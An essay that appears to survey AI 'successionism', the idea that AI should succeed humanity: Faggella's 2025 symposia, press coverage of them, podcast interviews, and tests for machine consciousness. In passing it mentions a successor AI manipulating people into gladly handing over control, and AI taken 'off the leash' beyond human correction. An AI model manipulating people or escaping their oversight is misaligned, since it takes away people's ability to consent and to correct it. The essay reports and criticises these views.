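The WIRED report names only the three speakers as participants, and none of them was there as the builder of a leading AI model. But in a LinkedIn post that Tangermann quotes, Faggella said his guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". According to Robison, he also claimed that researchers from all the top Western AI laboratories attended.

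He was well placed to attract such guests, since Koetsier credits him with interviewing nearly 1,000 AI leaders. Still, his range of company valuations would be accurate even if only two founders attended, and his claim about philosophers depends on whom he considers important. A lab researcher might also have come out of curiosity, so attendance doesn't show that a person wants a successor, let alone that their employer does.

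Robison saw guests with non-alcoholic cocktails and cheese plates, and later sitting cross-legged on the floor taking notes. One wore a shirt that read "Kurzweil was right", referring to Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that machines will overtake human intelligence. During a break, people debated the AI race between the United States and China. The chief executive of an AI start-up told her that other intelligences must already exist in the galaxy and that whatever people were building was trivial by comparison. If that is true, the project is less grand and less urgent, because intelligence would already exist elsewhere.

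### From WIRED to the retellings

Tangermann repeated an organiser's boast as his own description of the guests, calling them "top AI researchers" in his headline and "a group of the top minds in AI" in his first sentence. He also introduced Faggella as a "generative AI entrepreneur", although Faggella's company does market research. The line above the article, "AGI is likely to end humanity", comes from Faggella's complaint that the laboratories know this and keep quiet about it, but on its own it reads like the meeting's conclusion.

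Tangermann distorted the speakers' arguments more. He named neither Davis nor Johnson and merged their ideas. In his version, machines should learn to pursue "the good", or people risk "enslaving an entity capable of suffering". But teaching a machine to be good would not stop its owners from enslaving it, so a reader who met the argument only in Futurism could fairly have concluded that it made no sense. Johnson argued that the risk of enslavement comes from ignorance about consciousness, and he offered "the good" as an alternative to permanent obedience.

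Today's General Counsel summarized each speaker's views separately and fairly, in a sentence or two, but it changed Faggella's definition. It wrote that AI may become so superior, morally and intellectually, that it "should guide the future of life on Earth". This leaves out the part of his definition about people being glad. The summary is harsher than his definition but not very far from his view, since he does argue that people should be glad if the successor is good enough.

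The same article complained that the symposium did not acknowledge climate change or threats to democracy. This is a weak criticism of the programme, since an afternoon on one subject can hardly cover every other. It is a stronger objection to Faggella's belief that whether to create a godlike AI is the most important political question, because a reader who doubts that AGI is close will think that elections and emissions come first. The advice to lawyers to prepare for new law on intellectual property and liability for autonomous systems fits the occasion rather oddly. Liability law works because a court can make a machine's owner pay, but a successor that decided the future of life would have no owner and could not be made to pay itself.

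Tangermann mainly objected that the guests had steeped themselves in a "largely fantastical vision" of technology that was nowhere near existing. He cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple researchers had released the week before, which tested AI models on increasingly hard puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 7 moves with 3 discs and 1,023 with 10. The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero.

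Critics soon replied that some of the larger puzzles required answers longer than the models could write, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Even a flawless result would have applied only to the models of mid-2025 and could not have established how long later models would take to improve. The result also had no bearing on what would make a machine a worthy successor, because that doesn't depend on when the machine arrives. The date does matter to Faggella's urgency, and Tangermann was right that the speakers assumed an early one without arguing for it.

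Before he saw any of the coverage, Faggella had addressed the most alarming reading of the event. "This is not an advocacy group for the destruction of man," he told Robison, adding that it was one for "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", to make sure that people were going in the right direction. Tangermann closed his article with the second remark and left out the first. Today's General Counsel used neither but reported the warning about recklessness.

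Both remarks are consistent with what Faggella had been saying since early 2024. But some of the people who found the symposium disturbing would object just as strongly to a gentle, well-planned disappearance of humanity as to destruction in that sense. A slower pace would give them more time but wouldn't change the outcome Faggella hopes for.

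## The New York symposium, September 2025

Three months later Faggella held a second symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences, and this time one of the speakers told the audience that AI should remain a tool. The main account of the meeting is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended. No episode of The Trajectory released between that September and early March 2026 is a recording of the event.

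At least one summary of Samuel's article gives the wrong year for the symposium. *Could AI Succeed Humanity?*, published by the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, dates it to September 2023, but Samuel wrote in May 2026 that it took place "last September", which means 2025. The 2023 date would put the New York symposium almost two years before the San Francisco one, and before Faggella had released any interviews about successors. The summary also says the Academy hosted the symposium. Samuel says only that it took place there, which doesn't show that the Academy supported the idea.

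### Brad Carson's dissent

The dissenting speaker was Brad Carson, a former congressman who was later Under Secretary of the Army and acting Under Secretary of Defense for personnel. He now heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told the symposium, adding that there was "an option out there where AI is just a tool for us."

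Samuel notes that this is a normal thing to say in most circles, but Faggella had ruled out the subject when he invited WIRED's reporter to the San Francisco event.

Carson's claim that AI can be kept a tool matters more than his preference for keeping it one. Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable, and if he is right, wanting AI to stay a tool is as futile as wanting never to grow old. Carson has argued elsewhere that people have pulled back dangerous technology before, citing the recombinant DNA work that biologists halted in the 1970s. They paused some experiments in 1974, and the next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume. The example shows that scientists can stop work that worries them, but they stopped for only months, in a small field with little money at stake. It supports a pause better than a permanent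 limit, and Faggella wants a pause too.

The problem Johnson raised in San Francisco also applies to Carson's option, since people who use a machine as "just a tool" might be enslaving something that can suffer. But unlike people who want a conscious heir, people who want tools can fall back on narrow programs, such as ones that predict the shapes of proteins, which hardly anyone suspects of having feelings.

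Faggella told Carson, "You're a brave man for entering this room!" and said it was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you." This was Faggella's impression of his own guests, and Samuel reports no vote. It is unclear what the guests disagreed with. Someone who hoped to merge with AI, or who thought a conscious machine should have rights, could reject "just a tool" without wanting humanity to end.

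The remark is also an admission that most people outside the room would side with Carson. That is awkward for Faggella, who wants people to hand over the future *gladly*. He could reply that people would feel differently once they met a good enough successor. But nobody can test this in advance, and a successor clever enough to deserve their gladness could probably also manipulate them into feeling it.

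For now, Carson and Faggella agree more than this exchange suggests. Carson's remarks would put him in the progression column of Faggella's matrix, where Faggella thinks policy should stay for now. Soon afterwards, Faggella interviewed him for his series on the United States and China, in The Trajectory's *Brad Carson* (2025), released on 24 October. Faggella wrote in the notes that Carson focused on "responsibility, understanding, and restraint", though listeners might expect a man with his background to see AGI as an arms race to win by any means.

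The notes also describe fear as a possible "strategic liability". If each government believes that the other is about to build AGI, each will speed up and take the other's haste as proof that it was right to worry. Faggella and Carson would both like to prevent this. If they succeeded, Faggella would eventually want to go on to posthuman minds, while Carson would presumably be content to stop.

### Faggella's talk

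Faggella told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. He said people could ask questions that would tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes", or they could ask "the cosmic questions".

This poorly describes the people who disagree with him. People with Down's syndrome usually have an extra chromosome beyond the normal 23 pairs, and hardly anyone thinks this affects how much they matter. A father who wants his daughter to have a future isn't thinking about her chromosomes either. Aaronson rejects any prejudice in favour of flesh but still wants a successor's values to grow out of human ones. So a person can ask Faggella's cosmic questions and answer them differently.

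He then asked the audience to consider some "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities, beginning with his image of the flame and the torch. In Samuel's account, the flame this time was consciousness, which might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could spread consciousness much further than people can, and create bliss and kinds of value they could never imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

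If consciousness is that rare, and as precious as Faggella believes, people should be very reluctant to stake it on a machine. Suppose that engineers were 90 per cent sure that an AI was conscious, and that no other life in the universe could feel anything. Replacing humanity with the AI would then carry a one in ten chance of ending all experience for good. Letting the AI settle other stars while people stayed on Earth would offer most of the same benefit without that risk, provided that the AI left them alone.

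The audience applauded loudly, but it is unclear which idea they were applauding. Many people reject preserving the species "as it is", including transhumanists and anyone who would like to rid their grandchildren of an inherited disease. Some of those clapping may have agreed with Faggella that change is good without agreeing that humans should make way for something else.

### Drinks on the balcony

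Samuel was invited on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She explains that the attendees know their view is taboo. The condition resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. It probably made the guests franker, because an employee of an AI company can anonymously say things that might get him fired if his name were attached. But nobody else can ask an unnamed speaker what he meant or find out how senior he is. The only speakers from the event whom Samuel quotes by name are Faggella and Carson, so Carson was presumably a keynote speaker.

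After the talks, Faggella and a couple of dozen guests had cocktails on a nearby hotel balcony. Some were transhumanists, while others wanted humanity to produce descendants that left it behind. Not all of the guests accepted the label "AI successionist".

A biologist sitting across from Samuel was very excited about merging humans with AI. He wanted people to have AI work out the best way to do this, then "take it off the leash" and let it control its own evolution and, by extension, ours. He said only a select group of people would reach the next stage.

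The biologist's plan would leave out many living people, even though merger usually sounds like the moderate option because living people take part in it. Minsky thought that people who turned themselves into machines would have no reason to talk of "us" and "them", but this plan would create a "them" of everyone who wasn't selected. In Moravec's version, those who stayed human would at least keep the Earth and a pension. Samuel does not report what the biologist expected to happen to the people left out.

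She suspects that the people chosen would be those privileged enough to drink cocktails at AI symposia. But if people had already given up control of the AI, they could not hold it to any agreement about whom to include, so even the biologist would have no guarantee of a place.

The man sitting beside Samuel, a researcher at one of the major AI companies, went further and said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all. He reasoned that companies had trained their AIs on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

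This is a weaker version of Moravec's argument that machines would inherit human culture. A library also contains human text, but nobody would say that humanity had survived if only its books remained. The researcher could answer that a language model does much more than a library, since it can explain a poem or write a new one. But a model can learn how people write about grief without grieving, and under Faggella's own standard a successor that felt nothing would be unworthy, however much human writing it had learned from. The argument also would not cover the agents Sutton wants to build, which would learn mostly from their own experience.

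The researcher also can't be okay with it on anyone else's behalf. Calmly accepting your own death doesn't give you the right to accept it for your neighbours. The researcher may have had such doubts himself, since "on the cosmic level" suggests that he might feel differently about his own family.

### Who attended

According to Samuel, the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. She cites this as evidence that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her account of who attended is more reliable than Faggella's account of his San Francisco guests, because as the organiser he had an obvious reason to boast and she did not. But she is a critic of the idea, and critics also have some reason to stress the reach of what they see as a threat.

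She doesn't say how many guests came from each company or think tank, so those from a large company may have been a tiny fraction of its staff. Nobody surveyed the guests, so we can't tell how many of the laboratory staff agreed with the researcher on the balcony and how many came because a friend had invited them. Carson, who runs a policy group, came to argue the other side. Samuel, who also attended, wants a new humanism to defeat the successionists.

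As in San Francisco, attendance is not evidence of what the companies want. Samuel writes that most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values, an aim she says successionists think is wrong. She does not report that any of the organisations officially favours a successor. An employee who privately hoped for one would have to persuade colleagues, or work against them, before that hope affected what the company built.

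Still, a small group could matter if its members held the right jobs. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks reported in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do happen to be "positioned in stations of great influence". This description fits the New York guests better than "not a fringe view" does, because Faggella thought they were in the minority almost everywhere else. To judge how much influence they have, one would need to know what they do at work. A researcher who helps decide how a company trains its models has far more say than an employee who maintains its billing software, and Samuel does not say what the man on the balcony did.

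### New York and San Francisco

The two gatherings had the same organiser and the same theme, but New York had a wider reported range of opinion.

| | San Francisco, June 2025 | New York, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A private mansion | The New York Academy of Sciences |
| Size | About 100 people | No total reported; a couple of dozen went on for drinks |
| Reported audience | AI founders, philosophers and laboratory researchers, according to Faggella | People from three named AI companies and from policy think tanks, according to Samuel |
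| Speakers named | Ginevra Davis, Michael Edward Johnson, Faggella | Brad Carson, Faggella |
| Reported opinions | Different ways to produce a good successor | AI as a tool, merger with AI, acceptance of human extinction |

The biggest difference from the San Francisco symposium is the inclusion of Carson, who wants humans to stay in charge. Faggella had often interviewed people with that view, but none had spoken in San Francisco. Carson's argument was also more practical in New York than it would have been among founders and philosophers, because some of the people there work on government policy and may help decide whether that remains possible.

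The rest of the difference may come from how the two events were reported. The most extreme opinions from New York come from a conversation over drinks, and WIRED's report might have included similar ones from some of the San Francisco guests if its reporter had asked for them and quoted the answers. Her report appeared within days and mostly described the event. Samuel's appeared eight months later and argued against the views she had heard, and a writer doing that will naturally choose the remarks that best illustrate those views.

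There seems to be no reliable report of a third symposium in 2026. The five episodes Faggella released between 14 August and 25 September that year were all interviews, and he mentioned no new gathering in their notes. He used the notes to invite listeners to the Philosophy Circle, his name for live calls in which they can question his guests.

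## The interviews from 2025 to autumn 2026

In October 2024, Faggella announced that the Worthy Successor series had finished after six interviews, but it reached its 34th episode, with the philosopher David Pearce, on 25 September 2026. As of 6 October, that was the newest of the 69 episodes of The Trajectory online, about half of which were about successors. The first 13 successor interviews took Faggella just over a year, and the next 21 took eleven months. The table sorts 25 of the 28 episodes after Bach's by the guest's field.

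| Field | Guests, with episode numbers |
|---|---|
| AI research and industry | Richard Ngo (8), Emmett Shear (11), Blaise Agüera y Arcas (14), Weaver Weinbaum (24), Ben Goertzel (26), Lee Spector (27), Davidad (33) |
| Philosophy | Peter Singer (10), Joe Carlsmith (15), Michael Edward Johnson (17), Susan Schneider (20), Luciano Floridi (25), Vincent C. Müller (28), Benjamin Bratton (30), Henry Shevlin (31), David Pearce (34) |
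| Biology and brain science | Ed Boyden (13), David Sloan Wilson (18), Terrence Deacon (29) |
| Cosmology, complexity and long-run evolution | Martin Rees (12), Brian Thomas Swimme (19), John Smart (21), Stephen Wolfram (22), Francis Heylighen (23) |
| Economics | Robin Hanson (16) |

Philosophers and brain researchers had also appeared in the first six episodes. The newcomers study evolution, complex systems and the history of the universe, and are used to thinking about species that come and go. Swimme, a cosmologist, told Faggella that humanity is one expression of a larger creative process and not the centre of value. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, went further in The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025). He sees humanity as a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of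 a more diverse future.

Several of the new guests disagreed with Faggella. Deacon, for example, called AI a "deep fake of intelligence", according to the title in Faggella's episode list.

### Richard Ngo: many good futures

In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, Faggella introduces Ngo as an AGI researcher who worked for long periods at OpenAI and DeepMind. A state space is the set of all the conditions a system could be in, such as every legal position in chess. The title suggests that the future could turn out well in many ways, some of them very different from each other.

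Ngo explores these outcomes largely through fiction, and Faggella directed listeners to his stories. Hsu's *Dreamers and Doomers* describes a collection of 22 stories that Ngo published in December 2025. The title story, *The Gentle Romance*, opens with a man who wears augmented-reality glasses for months with the AI assistant switched off, because he dislikes the idea of an AI watching and judging him. The subtitle refers to a journey from AI assistant to "full-virtuality".

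A story like this draws attention to how people reach a future as well as to the future itself. They might reach one good future by small steps that anyone could refuse, and another, just as good, only through a war. Faggella's definition covers the successor's traits but not how it came to power, though he cares a great deal about that when he discusses policy. Ngo's approach therefore amends Faggella's framing. The two traits could still be used to rule out bad futures, but not to choose among the rest.

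Someone would still have to choose among the good futures or find a way for several to coexist. Ngo has since worked on a more general form of this problem. According to The Metagame's *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*, he left OpenAI to do independent research on coalitions, virtue ethics and the foundations of cooperation.

In November 2025, Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI alignment, described the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI rather than a single entity, according to Faggella's summary. People could belong to such a civilisation, so they would not have to hand the future to anyone else.

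### Emmett Shear: a new kind of cell

Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch, was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, and now runs Softmax, an AI alignment company. In *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, Faggella describes Shear's vision of AGI as a living system that joins other intelligent life as a new type of cell might join a body.

Shear wants AI to be part of the tissue because he thinks the usual alternative, steering it, is either mistaken or cruel. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he says that most alignment research is about steering, and he calls a machine that people steer a tool, but a being that has no choice and can't steer them back a slave. He prefers what he calls "organic alignment". a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* describes this as teaching AI systems to care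 about people and to refuse harmful requests, which Softmax pursues through simulations with many agents. Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* adds that he wants an AI to care for its local community instead of following rigid rules.

Shear compares AGI to a new cell in a body that also contains us. On this view, AGI would not succeed humans, just as a liver cell does not succeed a skin cell, so Faggella's word "successor" does not fit. Shear also asks for care, which Faggella's standard leaves out.

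The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, though. A human body discards billions of cells every day without harm, so the tissue of intelligent life might flourish while losing all its human cells. Cells also have a reason to cooperate that humans and AIs lack. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still helps the body pass on the genes they share.

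Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Faggella that evolution has moved towards greater complexity through cooperation and merging, starting with partnerships between simple organisms. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, might be a better model for a partnership between people and AI. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago, and the two stay together because neither can now live without the other. But people lived without AI until very recently, and AI will need people only until machines can run the power stations and chip factories, so their partnership would become one-sided unless somebody designed it not to.

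### Stephen Wolfram: no ladder to climb

Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, rejected the terms of the question. According to Faggella's notes to *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a “Successor” Exist?*, he argued that weather systems and geological processes may perform computations as sophisticated as those of a human mind. If so, intelligence does not rise in steps from crabs to humans to AGI.

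His reason comes from very simple programs. One starts with a row of squares, all white except for one black square. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is black, the new square is black only if the other two are both white. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black if either of the other two is black. The rule is easy to apply, but nobody has found a general way to get the colour of the middle square in the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

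Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible, and Faggella lists the idea among the topics of their conversation. An eclipse is different, because an astronomer can calculate its date without simulating every day in between. Fat Tony's Podcast, summarising another interview with Wolfram, calls such cases "pockets of reducibility" and says that science advances by finding them. Wolfram thinks that almost anything whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, which would include both storms and brains, does computation as sophisticated as anything else can do.

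Faggella has a fairly good answer to this part. Two computers may be able to run all the same programs, but one might take a thousand years to finish a job that takes the other an hour, and that difference matters to anyone who needs the result. He also cares about experience, and as far as anyone knows, a storm has none, however hard its path is to predict.

Wolfram also suggested, more damagingly for Faggella, that goodness, suffering and moral progress may be concepts that don't apply outside the present human context. The summary on Fat Tony's Podcast compares morals to a form of compression, which would make them something like short descriptions that help humans cope with a complicated world. Other minds might compress the world differently, and nobody could call their version an improvement. Faggella would then have no undiscovered goods to look for, only unfamiliar states neither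 better nor worse than ours.

Wolfram's claim is easier to believe about moral progress than about suffering, because a dog with a broken leg is in pain whatever concepts humans use. If he is right, people have no cosmic reason to step aside. A mother who decides that goodness is a purely human idea will still pull her son out of the road, and people would likewise keep their ordinary reasons for wanting to stay.

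### Weaver Weinbaum: widening the space of goals

Weinbaum, an independent researcher who founded the computing project NUNET, came closest to Faggella's own view. He told Faggella in March 2026 that intelligence should expand the range of possible goals and values, rather than only optimise for goals fixed beforehand. He calls this "open-ended intelligence".

Weinbaum values growth that leads a mind to goals no one could have listed in advance, and Faggella requires it of any successor. A chess program plays to win for as long as it runs, but a girl who learns chess may find that she prefers inventing chess puzzles, then realize that she likes making beautiful things and take up sculpture, which neither she nor her teacher could have predicted at the first lesson. This kind of growth is hard to combine with alignment as most developers understand it, because they want an AI to keep the goals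 they intended.

The episode's title, "Designing Intelligence for Freedom and Care", adds care, which Faggella's two traits lack. A mind free to take up any goal might take up torture, and care would rule that out. But if the mind can revise all its values, it can revise care too. One way to deal with this is to protect a single value and leave the rest open, much as the German constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its guarantee of human dignity. A mind with one protected value would be slightly less free than a fully open-ended one but much safer to live with.

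Two guests in Faggella's newer series, "Stewarding the Flame", raised biological doubts about open-endedness. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman told Faggella in August 2026 that computers only move symbols around, whereas living things build themselves out of matter. He defines life partly by "catalytic closure", in which a set of molecules speeds up the making of its own members. He argued that evolution creates possibilities nobody could have listed in advance, and that no machine has ever done this. If he is right, a program that just keeps learning may fall short of Faggella's second trait. But the fact that no machine has done this yet doesn't show that none can, and Kauffman himself thought robots that build themselves might deserve real caution.

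The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry developed the theory of major transitions with John Maynard Smith. In such a transition, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole, as single cells did when they formed animals. He told Faggella in September that the real danger of advanced AI is evolvability, more than superintelligence or consciousness. Like Hendrycks, he worried about natural selection among AI systems that copy themselves, and he proposed precautions borrowed from research on infectious disease.

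Faggella could reply that he wants one mind that keeps growing rather than a population of competing copies. That reply would work for a mind in one building, but he also hopes that a successor will spread through the galaxy, and a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the sun. A mind spread over many stars would soon become many minds. If each could change and copy itself, they would evolve whether or not anyone intended it.

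### Luciano Floridi: sharing the infosphere

Floridi, who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, described to Faggella a world in which humans and AI coexist. He uses "infosphere" to mean the whole environment of information and everything that acts in it, including people and programs. They discussed new forms of agency in digital systems and, in Faggella's words, what it means for humanity to "share its environment" with them.

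Floridi has argued elsewhere that AI separates agency from intelligence, since a program can approve a loan or steer a car without understanding anything. On that view, the pressing question about digital agents is how people should live with them, and it arises long before any machine is fit to inherit the future. The question also doesn't depend on consciousness, because a bank's software can refuse families a mortgage without feeling anything.

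His information ethics departs further from Faggella's standard. Under it, every informational entity has at least a minimal, overridable worth, and needlessly destroying or corrupting one is an evil. Jeff Hawkins's archive, circling the sun with no one left to read it, would therefore still have some value. Faggella thinks value needs someone to experience it. Most people would probably agree with Faggella about a spreadsheet but hesitate over the only surviving copy of Homer.

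### Ben Goertzel: the primordial soup

Goertzel has worked on AGI for decades and founded SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI services. Faggella called his interview with Goertzel "The Primordial Soup of AGI Minds". The primordial soup is the mixture of chemicals in which life may have begun, and nobody designed the first cell that formed there. By analogy, a successor might arise from many AI systems that interact and recombine, without any company or government designing its character.

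Goertzel favours decentralisation because he fears central control, as Sutton did. But Faggella's standard would be of little use in the soup. A committee choosing an heir could consult a list of traits, but in the soup no one chooses the heir. At most, people could decide what to put into it and hope for a good result.

The history of life is also a reason to doubt that a soup stays varied. All known living things descend from a common ancestor, and any other early forms of life left no known survivors. Hanson, the economist, told Faggella in November 2025 that a successor must be adaptive. Anything that came to dominate the soup would certainly be adaptive, but it might be neither conscious nor kind.

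### David Pearce: suffering first

Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995 and founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998. He told Faggella that the pleasure-pain axis reveals a measure of disvalue built into the world. He argued that humanity's overriding duty is to phase out the biology of suffering in every living creature.

On HedWeb, his website, Pearce calls himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that he ranks outcomes first by how much suffering they contain and then, only if that is equal, by how much happiness. He calls the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant "hedonic zero", and he holds that abolishing everything below it is all that ethically matters.

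He thinks biotechnology can do this. In an argument published by Sentience Research, he says a few unusually cheerful people already show what such a life would be like, and that gene editing could raise everyone's pain threshold and baseline mood. In the abstract of a HedWeb talk, he extends the plan to the entire biosphere as a "pan-species welfare state". He and Faggella discussed reprogramming predators, so that lions would presumably no longer need to kill.

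Pearce rejects a digital heir. When you watch a red ball roll past, different parts of your brain process its colour, shape and motion, but you see one ball. Philosophers call the question of how this happens the binding problem. Pearce told Ludwig Raal in a HedWeb interview that no classical digital computer can solve it, so our machines will never become unified minds, and he calls a digital mind an oxymoron. Rees would have humanity step aside for machines if they are conscious, but on Pearce's account no digital computer will ever be conscious in the way that matters. The superintelligence Pearce hopes for would be a single subject of experience, able to explore billions of alien kinds of consciousness. It sounds much like Faggella's successor, but it couldn't run on today's chips.

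### Explorer and the limiter

To see how their values differ, we can set aside Pearce's doubts and imagine Explorer, an AI with a unified, conscious mind. Explorer looks for kinds of experience that nobody has had, and it can't tell in advance what a new one will be like. Of every thousand it tries, 999 are wonderful and one is an hour of agony. Its engineers could add a limiter that blocks any experience Explorer can't first prove to be painless. Explorer would then never suffer, but it would find only 50 of each thousand.

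Faggella's standard favours Explorer without the limiter, because that version is conscious, never stops developing, and finds almost twenty times as many new goods. Pearce would insist on the limiter because it prevents an hour of agony. No number of discoveries could change his verdict, and happiness plays no part in the comparison.

A classical utilitarian, who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, would ask how bad the hour is. Suppose each wonderful experience adds *g* and the agony subtracts *s*. The total is 999*g* − *s* without the limiter and 50*g* with it, so the limiter is worth fitting only if *s* exceeds 949*g*. Faggella can't simply use this sum, because it leaves out the *range* of value. He would have to say whether a completely new kind of agony extends the range. If it does, Explorer gets credit for creating that agony. If it doesn't, he needs some way to weigh terrible discoveries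 against wonderful ones, which his two traits don't provide.

It also matters who has the bad hour. People often accept pain for the sake of something better, such as when they run marathons or have children. If Explorer itself suffers and later decides that the discoveries were worth it, Pearce's verdict looks too strict. But if Explorer tests each new experience on a small separate mind that it creates and then deletes, one mind in a thousand would live for an hour in agony and get nothing in return. Pearce's verdict looks much better in that case, while Faggella's standard would still allow it.

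Many people who share Pearce's priorities hold a less absolute view. Toby Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* distinguishes several versions of the position, some stronger than others, before arguing against it. One common version gives absolute priority only to suffering beyond some threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* defends giving overriding importance to extreme suffering, and argues that classical utilitarianism faces worse counterexamples. Someone with that view would fit the limiter to prevent agony but might remove it if the worst experience in a thousand were a headache, whereas Pearce's version forbids even the headache.

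Alarmingly, this strict rule could rank a lifeless universe above a paradise. If the paradise is certain to contain no suffering, the two tie on suffering and the paradise wins on happiness. But if there is even a tiny chance that someone in the paradise will stub a toe, and Pearce ranks risky outcomes by expected suffering, the lifeless universe wins. Pearce says he is not plotting Armageddon, calls such implications contested, and campaigns for superhuman bliss. But an AI that applied the lexical rule literally might not share his restraint. Faggella would regard a lifeless universe as the worst possible outcome, since the flame would have gone out.

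Pearce and Faggella might agree in practice for a long time. EA Forum's *David Pearce* reports that Pearce considers his project compatible with many different values, so people could go on caring about football or poetry while their lowest moods rose above zero. In a list of highlights from a podcast on HedWeb (2026), he advises against exploring psychedelic states "until we've sorted out our reward circuitry", which implies that exploration can come later. Faggella has good reason to accept that order. If the limiter let Explorer find 50 out of a thousand new goods now, and a century of research made it safe to look for the rest, he would lose very little on the timescale he has in mind. They would disagree only if research could never remove the last bit of risk, in which case Pearce would keep the limiter forever and Faggella would eventually remove it.

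David Dalrymple, a mathematician and AI researcher known as Davidad, offered another way to settle such disputes. Until recently he led work on mathematically verifiable AI safety at ARIA, a British government research agency. In August 2026 he told Faggella that a successor needs wisdom above all, and that intelligence, sentience and survival are not enough. He defined wisdom as grasping facts about what ought to be, just as knowledge is grasping facts about what is. If such facts exist, they presumably include whether to fit the limiter, and a wise successor would know the answer. But the engineers have to decide about the limiter before they switch Explorer on, so its wisdom can't help them.

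### From the successor to the flame

Faggella still introduces the series in the words he used in the autumn of 2024, but he has changed the text that follows. In an older copy of the notes for Shear's interview, he ended with the podcast's three standing questions. In the copy on the site that hosts his podcast, he instead writes that AGI and the merging of people with machines "are going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity", and asks how to ensure a good trajectory for future life. He must have made the change after that episode came out in 2025.

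The old second question was what kind of posthuman future people were moving towards, *or should be*. In the new text, the expansion beyond humanity is taken as settled, and the only question is how to make it go well. The notes no longer include the question about who holds power over AGI, though Faggella kept interviewing people about it. In April 2026 he released the twelfth episode of his governance series, with Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology.

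"Stewarding the Flame" shows a larger change in what he asks. In 2023 he named the traits an heir must have to carry life's flame onward. By August 2026 he was asking guests what the flame is, meaning what living things have that other things lack. Kauffman told him that more computing power would not make an AI alive. A week later Connor Glass, who runs a company that makes implants to connect nerves with machines, said that AI already meets his own definition of life. Glass still described himself as on "team human" and thought humanity's next stage would be the cyborg.

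Faggella has also begun to ask what part humans should play as this happens. In his conversation with Davidad, he proposed two roles, "steward of the flame" and "ward of the cosmos". A steward would help to guide what comes next, and a ward would presumably live under the care of greater minds. They also discussed whether a "dignified retirement" for humanity was morally legitimate. Davidad did not accept that either role was right for everyone.

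## Could anyone recognise or build a worthy successor?

Faggella may be right that a conscious, ever-developing mind would make a fitting heir, and engineers may in principle be able to build one. They would still have to find out whether a particular machine was conscious, and make sure that this machine, rather than another, came to run the world. If they got it wrong, they probably couldn't regain control. Someone worried about these problems can accept Faggella's whole standard and still refuse to hand anything over, and Faggella shares some of the worry.

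### Testing for consciousness

There is no accepted test of whether a machine is conscious. One of the best-known proposals is the AI Consciousness Test (ACT), which the philosopher Susan Schneider devised with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. An examiner asks the machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical parts, and whether it would prefer certain events to be in its past or its future, as most people would prefer a painful operation to be in the past. The examiner also brings up reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and people who swap bodies. Humans grasp these ideas easily because they know what it is like to be somebody, and Schneider and Turner hope that a machine without experiences would not grasp them so easily.

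The test is unreliable for language models because they learn from text that conscious people wrote. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, judged that advanced models could easily pass it unless their developers restricted them in training. A model trained on thousands of ghost stories can write fluently about leaving its body whether or not it feels anything. Schneider has since added an "interpretability component" for language models, which she describes in *Emergent Spacetime, the Megastructure Problem, and the Metaphysics of the Self*. Interpretability researchers study which activity inside a model produces its answers.

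That could expose some false positives. If a model's sentences about pain came from the same mechanism that lets it play fictional characters, nobody should treat them as reports. If a steady internal state produced the sentences and also made the model avoid certain tasks, the case for pain would be stronger. But researchers would need a theory of consciousness to determine whether the model felt that state or only had it, as a thermostat has a temperature reading.

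Theories of consciousness conflict over which AIs could be conscious. Anil Seth's "biological naturalism" ties consciousness to life. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post about his forthcoming article, Seth doubts that today's dominant kinds of AI could be conscious but is open to it in systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects nearly the opposite. He argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that, on several views that treat consciousness as a physical process, we should expect AIs to be conscious even if they don't share our preferences. He therefore gives even unaligned AIs moral value comparable to that of humans. Some philosophers add an argument from modesty. If intelligent beings have arisen on many planets out of many materials, it would be an odd coincidence if only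 those made like us could feel. This is a reason to think that some minds very different from ours are conscious, but not that every machine trained to write like a person is.

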